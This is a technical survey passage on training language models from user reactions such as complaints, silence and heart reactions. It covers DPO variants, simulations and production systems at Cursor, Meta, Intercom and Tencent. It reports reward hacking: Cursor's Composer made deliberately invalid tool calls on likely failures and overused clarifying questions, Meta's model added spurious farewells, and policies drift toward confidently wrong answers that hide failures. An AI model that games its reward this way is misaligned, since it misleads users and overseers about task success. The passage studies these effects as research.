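The complaint propensity e is still in the formula, so it can still reverse the ranking. In the earlier example, response A dissatisfies 30% of users, half of whom complain, and the confidently wrong response B dissatisfies 60%, a tenth of whom complain. Suppose that 5% of satisfied users give praise. Then 3.5% of A's users praise it and 15% complain, so 19% of the reactions to A are positive. For B, 2% praise it and 6% complain, so 25% of the reactions are positive, and B ranks higher, as it did when silence counted as approval.

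WildReward's result on the hard part of RM-Bench suggests that this problem was not severe, although the labels from a language model's own judgment may have helped.

### Pairing complaints with fresh responses

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that leaves out silent conversations. It uses WildFeedback, a set of about 89,000 conversations from WildChat. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 12% of them and satisfaction in 5%, and the method does not train on the remaining 83%.

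DRIFT uses direct preference optimization (DPO). Complaints supply the rejected response in each pair, and the model writes the preferred one itself:

1. Train briefly on 491 pairs in which a user disliked a response and approved of the revised version.
2. For each disliked response, have the current model write a new one. The prompt includes the user's complaint and asks for an improvement.
3. Train the model to prefer the new response over the disliked one.
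4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated model.

For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO minimizes

−log σ(s), where s = β [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))].

Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to these changes.

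Wang, Li and colleagues compared DRIFT with two other methods. SPIN uses responses that satisfied real users as the preferred examples and the model's own responses as the rejected ones. In IterDPO, the model writes both responses. The preferred one is written with the user's complaint in view, and the rejected one is written without it. The table gives results for two sizes of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 after two rounds of training. WildBench scores answers to difficult requests from real users, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer over a reference answer.

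| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 | 37.7% | 36.7% |
| Step 1 only | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.7% | 40.3% |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| IterDPO | 46.2 | 51.4 | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| DRIFT | 51.7 | 58.3 | 46.6% | 45.3% |

Part of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 comes from longer answers. Correcting for length shrinks the improvement over the untrained model from 9.0 to 3.0 points for the smaller model and from 8.7 to 1.4 for the larger one. The text of the complaint hardly mattered. When the model wrote its new responses without seeing the complaint, the smaller model still scored 51.0 on WildBench.

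Wang, Li and colleagues attribute DRIFT's stability to the difference between the two responses in each pair. DPO pushes the model toward one response and away from the other. If both come from the same distribution, these pushes cancel on average and learning stalls. DRIFT avoids this by using logged responses that users disliked, which stay different from what the improving model writes. The proof assumes much of what a developer would want to know, namely that the new response is often better than the disliked one by a fixed margin. It also compares the average size of single updates under DRIFT with the size of the average update under SPIN, but large single updates can still cancel. The direct evidence is better, because over five rounds the smaller model's WildBench score under DRIFT peaked at 52.5 in the fourth and was 51.2 in the fifth, while scores under the other two methods declined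 after the first.

#### Whether the complaints made the difference

DRIFT's lead over SPIN could come from the direction of training rather than from complaints being more useful than approval. SPIN trains Qwen to imitate the logged responses, which all came from ChatGPT, while DRIFT trains it to move away from them. If Qwen's own answers were usually better than the logged ones, DRIFT would help and SPIN would do harm regardless of what the users thought.

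A second experiment is consistent with this explanation. Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the training on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores decide which response to reject and no user is involved. The two models reached 50.3 and 59.3 on WildBench, about as high as with real complaints. A fairer test would reject logged responses at random, or reject those that satisfied the user, and have the model write the preferred ones as before. If this worked as well as DRIFT, the complaints would have added nothing. (When Liu and colleagues compared prompts that drew complaints with random prompts, they found little or no advantage.)

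Dropping silent conversations avoids mislabeling unreported failures as good examples. But it also means that DRIFT learns nothing from those failures, and that users who object readily have more influence on the model.

### Learning from rejected responses alone

DRIFT still needs a preferred response for every complaint. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, do without one. Their policy maximizes

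−(average of log π(y) over rejected responses) − β · KL(π_ref, π).

The first term makes rejected responses less likely. By itself it would ruin the policy, because the logarithm has no lower limit, so the objective would keep growing as the probability of a rejected response approached zero. The second term keeps the policy close to a reference policy, usually an earlier version of itself. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here grows without limit if the policy stops producing something the reference policy would produce.

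The second term follows from the goal. The ideal policy is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by the chance that it is acceptable, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The chance that a response is acceptable is 1 minus the chance that it is rejected. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues substitute this into the objective, the "1" becomes the KL term and the rest becomes the term for rejected responses. The derivation also gives β as 1 divided by the share of responses that are rejected, but for simplicity they use one constant for all prompts.

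In most experiments they rejected the worse half of the responses, so the derivation gives β = 2, the value they normally used for learning from rejections alone. In simulated robot control, learning from rejections worked only with β above about 1 and could collapse quickly without the KL term. Learning from accepted responses worked with every β they tried, including zero.

A robot block-stacking experiment shows what negative examples can add. It used 140,000 recorded attempts, and a learned value function labeled the steps in the first 40,000 as good or bad.

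| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all attempts | 24 |
| Imitate the good steps only | 27 |
| Imitate all attempts and favor the good steps | 26 |
| Imitate all attempts and avoid the bad steps | 77 |
| Imitate all attempts, favor the good steps and avoid the bad ones | 93 |

Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built this dataset to make the effect strong and that the effect may be weaker elsewhere. They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A reward model ranked four responses to each prompt. The policy improved even when it learned only from the two worst responses, though it improved faster when it learned from all four.

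None of these labels came from users, and in each experiment the value function or reward model evaluated every response that needed a label. Users, by contrast, don't complain about every bad response, and their complaints concern responses by an older version of the assistant. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that when training data come from a different policy than the one being trained, giving positive rewards more weight than negative ones helps. This is a reason for caution about training on logged complaints alone.

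#### How silence returns through the KL term

Silence still affects a policy trained with this objective on a complaint log, because the KL term preserves whatever the reference policy does, including failures that nobody reported. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt badly 20% of the time, and users complain about a quarter of the bad answers. The complaint rate is 5%, so if the developer treats complaints as the full set of rejected responses, the derivation gives β = 1/0.05 = 20. The table shows how often the best policy would still answer badly for different values of β.

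| β | Bad answers |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15.8% |
| 10 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0% |

With β = 20, the policy gives bad answers as often as they occur among silent conversations in the example log. It has learned to reproduce the conversations that drew no complaint, as it would if silence were counted as approval. The correct value is β = 5, which is 1 divided by the base rate of 20%. Below 5, the objective has no maximum and the policy could collapse. The developer therefore needs to know the base rate here too, and β = 5 works only if users are equally likely to complain about every kind of bad answer.

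Bad answers would also fall, from 15.8% to 12.3%, if the developer deployed the first policy, collected new complaints and trained again with β set to 1 divided by the new complaint rate. No number of rounds would remove failures that never draw complaints.

### Abstaining until the verdict is clear

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model learns from its users' reactions every night for weeks. The models were small versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the smaller one attempted 30 purchases a day in WebShop, a simulated online store. A simulated shopper reacted to each attempt, a second small model classified the reaction, and the shopping model trained overnight on the attempts that model judged successful. The shopping model's score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases on separate test tasks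 matched the request.

With the true outcomes instead of a reader, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Most of this improvement came from learning to complete any purchase, which the model had done in only 19% of test tasks before training.

#### Polite failures

Some shoppers in the simulation gave up politely. One asked for loafers, got nothing, and wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. An early version of the reader gave this reaction the highest possible rating. In three of the five runs with this reader, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night. Its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. Failed attempts made up at least 96% of what the model learned from in those runs. In the other two runs, the score reached 55 and 57.

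Kongsilp then built a reader that first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If it isn't, the model learns nothing from that attempt. On recorded reactions, the new reader mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the old one. It also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. This test overstates the new reader's accuracy because Kongsilp wrote the reader's labeling guide after seeing the earlier collapse and included an example almost identical to the loafers message.

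Four of the five runs with the new reader scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 the model reached with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the model learned from true outcomes. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp did not test a model that learned from two correct lessons a day.

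#### Failures that the customer cannot see

In a second setting, the model worked in customer service, changing bookings and orders in a database the customer could not see. Customers often sincerely thanked the model for work it had done wrong. The reader understood their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures. These failures had a complaint propensity of zero, and because they came with praise, a rule that ignores silence would not have filtered them out.

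Training on customers' reactions lowered the larger model's success rate over all test tasks from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so the nightly training itself caused some of the decline. The harm from using customers' reactions is clearest on airline tasks, which the model practiced in both cases. Its success rate on those tasks ended at 35% with true outcomes and 2% with customers' reactions.

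#### What the correlation shows

Across 97 two-week runs in WebShop, the share of failures among a model's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. The correlation was −0.61 without the runs that used true outcomes. Kongsilp points out that the correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model can only produce failures to learn from.

The first night gives better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. In 20 runs with a reader, seven models learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of them ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the remaining 13 models, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and the other, which never learned from anything, ended at 6. A larger model that receives thousands of lessons at once would presumably be less sensitive to one bad example.

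These experiments test what happens when a reader mistakes politeness for approval. They do not test bare silence, which the readers mostly treated as unclear. The simulation's settings allow a rough estimate of what would happen if every reaction without a complaint counted as success. When the model bought nothing, the shopper gave up about 50% of the time, asked again 30% of the time and said nothing 20% of the time. An untrained model fails to buy anything in roughly 24 of its 30 daily attempts. In about 17 of those, the shopper would give up or say nothing, and these failures would become training examples on the first night, alongside about six purchases at most. A collapse seems likely, but this depends on a very weak starting model. An assistant that satisfies most of its users would start with a much smaller share of failures among its conversations without a complaint.

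### The missing comparison

No experiment here trains the same model on the same real log three times, with silence counted as approval, corrected by a PU method, and dropped. The closest ones each leave out part of this:

- Pang and colleagues used one log, but compared counting neutral messages as approval with counting them as disapproval.
- Peng and colleagues compared promoting some neutral messages with dropping them, and never counted them all as good.
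- Wang, Li and colleagues dropped silence in DRIFT and never trained on it.
- The ImplicitRM simulations compared counting silence with correcting for it, but hid the labels at random.
- Kongsilp compared ways of reading reactions, all from simulated users.

Much of the missing experiment would take little work, because Peng and colleagues' procedure already identifies the neutral messages in WildChat. A team could train one reward model with those messages labeled as approval, one with them weighted by Elkan and Noto's method or a version with varying propensities, and one without them. The team could then train a copy of the same policy with each reward model.

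Evaluation is the expensive part because held-out complaints have the same bias as the training data. The team would therefore have to deploy the three policies to random groups of users and survey a random sample of each group.

The three policies may turn out similar if complaining depends only on the user and the prompt. They should differ most on responses whose wording affects whether people complain, such as confident mistakes, so the team would need to include a correction that lets the propensity vary with the response.

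## Optimizing a model against complaints, in theory and in production

A developer who trains a policy with reinforcement learning usually wants a higher reward and also wants the policy to stay close to the model it started from. Without the second goal, the policy can drift into strange responses that the reward model scores badly because it never saw anything like them. The usual objective is

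average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy comes to favor responses that the starting model rarely gave. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. (Abdolmaleki and colleagues measured the divergence in the other direction, so their values of β are not comparable with those below.)

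For a single prompt, the objective is the policy's average of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −β log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))],

where r(y) is the reward. Rescaling π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) so that it adds up to 1 over all responses turns it into a probability distribution and changes the objective only by a constant. The rest of the objective is −β times the policy's divergence from that distribution, which is highest when the two are the same. The best policy is therefore

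π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

In other words, training multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(difference in reward / β). If the reward is 1 − e(x)d(x), the 1 cancels, because it is the same for every response:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(−e·d/β).

Real training stops short of this optimum, but the formula gives the direction in which the reward pushes.

### A constant label frequency

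If every dissatisfied user complains with the same probability c, the exponent is −c·d/β, which equals −d/(β/c). Training on complaints then gives the same policy as training on true satisfaction with a penalty of β/c instead of β. With c = 25%, the penalty is effectively four times as strong, so the policy moves in the right direction but not as far as it would if trained on true satisfaction with penalty β.

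Suppose the starting model chooses equally often between a response that dissatisfies 30% of users and one that dissatisfies 60%, and β is 0.05. Optimizing the true reward would multiply the odds of the better response by exp(0.30/0.05), or about 400, and dissatisfaction would fall from 45% to 30%. With c = 25%, optimizing against complaints multiplies the odds by only about 4.5, and dissatisfaction falls to 35%. Dividing β by four would remove the difference. If the developer adds the complaint reward to other rewards, such as one for safety, the complaint reward has only a quarter of its intended weight.

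Some training methods largely cancel the scale factor c. GRPO, which the ImplicitRM simulations use, does so by normalizing the rewards for each prompt to a standard spread. But the reward model's errors do not necessarily shrink with c, and the normalization magnifies them along with the real differences in reward.

### When some users complain more than others

If the complaint propensity e depends only on the user, each user has a separate effective penalty of β/e. The programmers and poets from earlier complain about 50% and 10% of failures. Suppose the policy chooses for both groups between the two responses above, which have failure rates of 30% and 60%. Training multiplies the odds of the better response by 20 for programmers and by 1.8 for poets, and programmers end up getting it 95% of the time and poets 65%. Both groups gain, but the group that complains more often gains much more.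 Normalizing within each prompt removes this difference if the policy can distinguish the two kinds of user, because e is then the same for all the responses being compared.

If the policy can't distinguish frequent complainers from other users, it has to choose one response for everyone, and the frequent complainers count for more in that choice. In the earlier example of experts and beginners, one response dissatisfies 40% of users and the other 25%, yet the naive reward multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 1.6. Normalizing doesn't help, because the naive reward already ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

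### When the response affects whether users complain

Response A admits that it covers only part of the question, and response B is confidently wrong, so the naive reward is 85% for A and 94% for B. With β = 0.05, training on this reward multiplies the odds of B by exp(0.09/0.05), or about 6. Training on true satisfaction, which is 70% for A and 40% for B, would multiply the odds of A by about 400.

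The remedies for a constant c make this case worse. Dividing β by four would raise the factor in favor of B from 6 to about 1,340. If a group contains only A and B, normalization scores B at +1 and A at −1 whatever the size of the gap, so training pushes toward B as hard as the true reward would push toward A.

Training can also favor responses that were rare before. Because the reward depends on the product of e and d, halving the chance that a dissatisfied user complains has the same effect on the reward as halving dissatisfaction. Suppose the starting model sometimes gives a version of A without the admission. This version is just as incomplete, but users are less sure that anything is missing, and only 10% of the dissatisfied ones complain. Its complaint rate is 3% instead of 15%, so training multiplies its odds relative to the honest version by 11. A version that kept the admission and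 dissatisfied half as many users would gain a factor of only 4.5. Training can have this effect even if the policy never represents the idea of hiding a failure, as long as such responses turn up during training and score higher.

### Why estimates from old logs stop working

A team might measure c once and use it to correct its later figures. The table shows what would happen with responses A and B if the starting model gave them equally often and β were 0.05. In the last row, the policy from the first round of training is the starting model for a second round.

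| Policy | Share of B | Dissatisfied | Complaints | True c | Dissatisfaction estimated with the old c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 45.0% | 10.5% | 23.3% | 45.0% |
| Trained on true satisfaction | 0.2% | 30.1% | 15.0% | 49.8% | 64.2% |
| Trained on complaints, one round | 85.8% | 55.7% | 7.3% | 13.1% | 31.2% |
| Trained on complaints, two rounds | 97.3% | 59.2% | 6.2% | 10.5% | 26.7% |

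Training on complaints reduces complaints but increases dissatisfaction, and correcting with the old value of c makes the apparent improvement even larger. Anyone who chose between models by their complaint rates in a live test would reject the policy trained on true satisfaction, even though it is the best of the four.

In this example, users behave the same way before and after training. The label frequency falls only because the policy gives more of the responses that draw few complaints. A team that had measured e separately for A and B could still correct its figures. But it would have no measurement for kinds of responses that were rare or absent in the old log, such as A without the admission. Training may make those responses common.

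*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that users adapt their prompts to a model's earlier responses, so a new model also changes the prompts on which developers later evaluate it. This adaptation can produce novelty effects and reward hacking, in which a model scores better on its objective without serving the purpose behind it. If a new model improves on only some kinds of prompt, a test may not detect the improvement until users have discovered it. Users could plausibly adapt their complaints in a similar way. Those who find that objecting leads to better answers may object more, and those who find it useless may stop objecting or leave the product.

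### Cursor's coding model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The short cycle keeps the data "on-policy", meaning that they come from the model being trained or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it still helps.

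A short cycle partly solves the problem with old logs, because the complaint rates always come from a recent policy. It does not separate e from d, and it gives more weight to failures that users notice quickly. Most users react within an hour of a suggested edit, but a bug that surfaces the following week comes too late to affect the update that used the edit.

In live tests with Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The drop in dissatisfied messages could mean that the model failed less often or that users complained less often about its failures. The rise in surviving edits makes real improvement more likely, because users can remove a bad edit without complaining. But users also keep bad edits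 that they haven't recognized as bad, and the share of edits that survive will also rise if the model avoids difficult ones.

#### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

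A discarded example has no direct effect on training, so the broken calls presumably spread indirectly. On a task that usually fails, training makes the attempts that aren't discarded less likely. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so whatever isn't penalized becomes more likely. The same could happen if a team drops silent conversations from its training data, since responses that leave users silent wouldn't be penalized either. Counting silence as approval reinforces those responses more strongly, because they then earn the full reward.

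The other problem arose because part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never penalized asking too many. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

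Both behaviors resemble what a reward for silence would encourage, in that the model avoids a recorded failure without doing the task. They are easier to detect, though, because broken tool calls and a falling rate of edits are visible in the log. Silent dissatisfaction leaves no such trace, so there may be no examples to relabel and no trend to monitor.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training, but they argue that it is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that hacks the reward just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and are "less forgiving", so every attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. This argument is reasonable for hacks that annoy people, but it fails for hacks that make a failure harder to notice, because users don't report problems they haven't noticed. Jackson and colleagues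 also say that optimizing the reward improves the model if the reward "truly captures what users want", and a reward based on complaints meets that condition only if complaints track dissatisfaction. Code is a favorable case because a hidden mistake often causes an error later, whereas a wrong date in a chatbot's answer may never be noticed.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as models take on longer tasks and users judge a finished result. Complaints may also become harder to trace to their causes. Cursor notes, in its account of a later model, Composer 2.5, that one mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward. To train that model, Cursor added a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and trained the model toward the choices the hint made more likely.

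### Meta's heart reactions

In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, by contrast, silence counts against a response. If a is the chance that a satisfied user sends a heart, the reward is a(1 − d), and a policy can raise it by satisfying more users or by making satisfied users more likely to react.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a reward for helpfulness (weight 0.7), a reward for safety (weight 0.3) and a KL penalty. They differed in the weight on the predicted chance of a heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, training used the best of four sampled responses. That choice depends only on the order of the scores, so it didn't matter that hearts are rare and their predicted chances are small. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

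| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The model with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye for no apparent reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered each message with a farewell. Han and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which people often sent a heart to end a conversation and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both models with a heart reward also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

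The farewells account for little of the gain. If an extra 2.1% of responses contained "bye" and each was twice as likely to receive a heart, hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from a warmer tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

Some of the 28% increase almost certainly reflects users' greater willingness to react. If a had stayed constant, satisfaction would also have had to rise by 28%, which is impossible if more than 78% of responses already satisfied users. The 9.7% gain could be entirely real, but the test doesn't show that it is.

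Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained on heart reactions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Han and colleagues also found that it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, so they considered it useful mainly for tone. A team that checks a complaint model only against later complaints could find a similarly high correlation and still learn little about whether responses are accurate.

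Reward hacking was fairly easy to spot here because it added something to the responses. A policy trained on complaints might instead leave out admissions of uncertainty, which would be harder to notice when reading individual responses. Han and colleagues limited the reward hacking by choosing a smaller weight, and suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores well for helpfulness.

A later project at Meta relied less on user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained classifiers to predict several reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. Each classifier counts a missing reaction as 0, so the thumbs-down model is a naive classifier in the sense used here. The team kept only the thumbs-up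 and continuation models and used them to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators, because the user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Nie and colleagues call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

Seven of the eight models they deployed after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. Engagement was the project's goal, so this is not evidence that users were satisfied. Rewarding continuation also made BlenderBot's replies more controversial without making them more popular. Hearts have the opposite bias because they reward ending the conversation, so a team that used both signals might find that the biases partly cancel.

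### Intercom's check on silent customers

Intercom comes closest to rewarding silence. On the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026, its chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, said the company had built a model to predict whether an answer resolves a customer's question. He said this prediction is one of several rewards in Intercom's reinforcement learning, along with others for things like length and the use of bullet points. Reid described the resolution model as a proxy for the real signal from customers, but did not say whether its training data counts customers who left silently as successes. Intercom's model for retrieving help articles learns from customers who say that an answer resolved their question.

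Reid was clearer about how Intercom tests new models. It compares "soft" resolutions, which are assumed, with "hard" ones, which the customer confirms. There are about 30 to 40 hard resolutions for every 100 soft ones. A new model should raise soft resolutions without lowering hard ones, and the ratio between the two should stay roughly constant. Reid said the aim is to avoid building "a deflection machine", meaning one that turns customers away without helping them.

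This check would catch the drift toward response B. Suppose 5% of satisfied users confirm that an answer helped, whichever response they got. After one round of training on complaints, confirmations would fall from 2.8% to 2.2% of conversations while silence increased. The check depends on satisfied users staying equally willing to confirm.

*Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) reports an experiment in which Intercom delayed Fin's answers by 5 to 20 seconds in a random 10% of conversations. The delay raised the resolution rate by up to 2 percentage points, mostly because more customers left in silence. Some of them may have left before the answer appeared, and Intercom counts an answer as delivered even if nobody reads it. Confirmed resolutions also rose, by 0.4 points at the longer delays, and negative feedback seemed to fall. Satisfaction scores showed no clear change, although more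 customers answered the survey. Two further experiments gave similar results.

Tabacof's best explanation is that customers think a slow answer took more effort. If so, the delay may have made them somewhat more satisfied, or only more willing to click "yes". Either way, customers reacted differently to the same answers. A policy trained on resolutions could get a higher reward by writing longer answers that take more time to produce, and the check on hard resolutions would not detect this. Intercom now corrects for response time in its tests and has made Fin faster despite the result.

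The same caution applies to resolution rates as a measure of progress. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) says that one large gaming customer's rate rose from 68% to 75% when Fin switched to Apex, Intercom's own model, but does not separate silent resolutions from confirmed ones. VentureBeat reported an overall rate of 73.1% for Apex and 71.1% for the best general models. That lead is as large as the biggest effect of delay, but delay cannot explain it because Apex was also faster than its rivals. For the next version, Fin's product page reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions, which are a better measure because they don't include silence.

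### Training on what users did next

Tencent avoids interpreting silence by training a code-completion model on the code that developers end up with (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Echo*). When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. It then tracks the text between them until the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, and treats the final version as the right answer. A language model cuts this down to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks remove unsuitable examples. In live use, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

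A developer who ignores a bad suggestion and types the correct code has made no complaint, but the system still learns from the correction. If a developer accepts a faulty suggestion without noticing the fault, however, the system treats the silence as approval. The faulty code becomes the training target unless one of the checks removes it, and the suggestion is counted as a success in the acceptance rate. The method is also hard to apply to chatbots, because users rarely write the answer they should have received.
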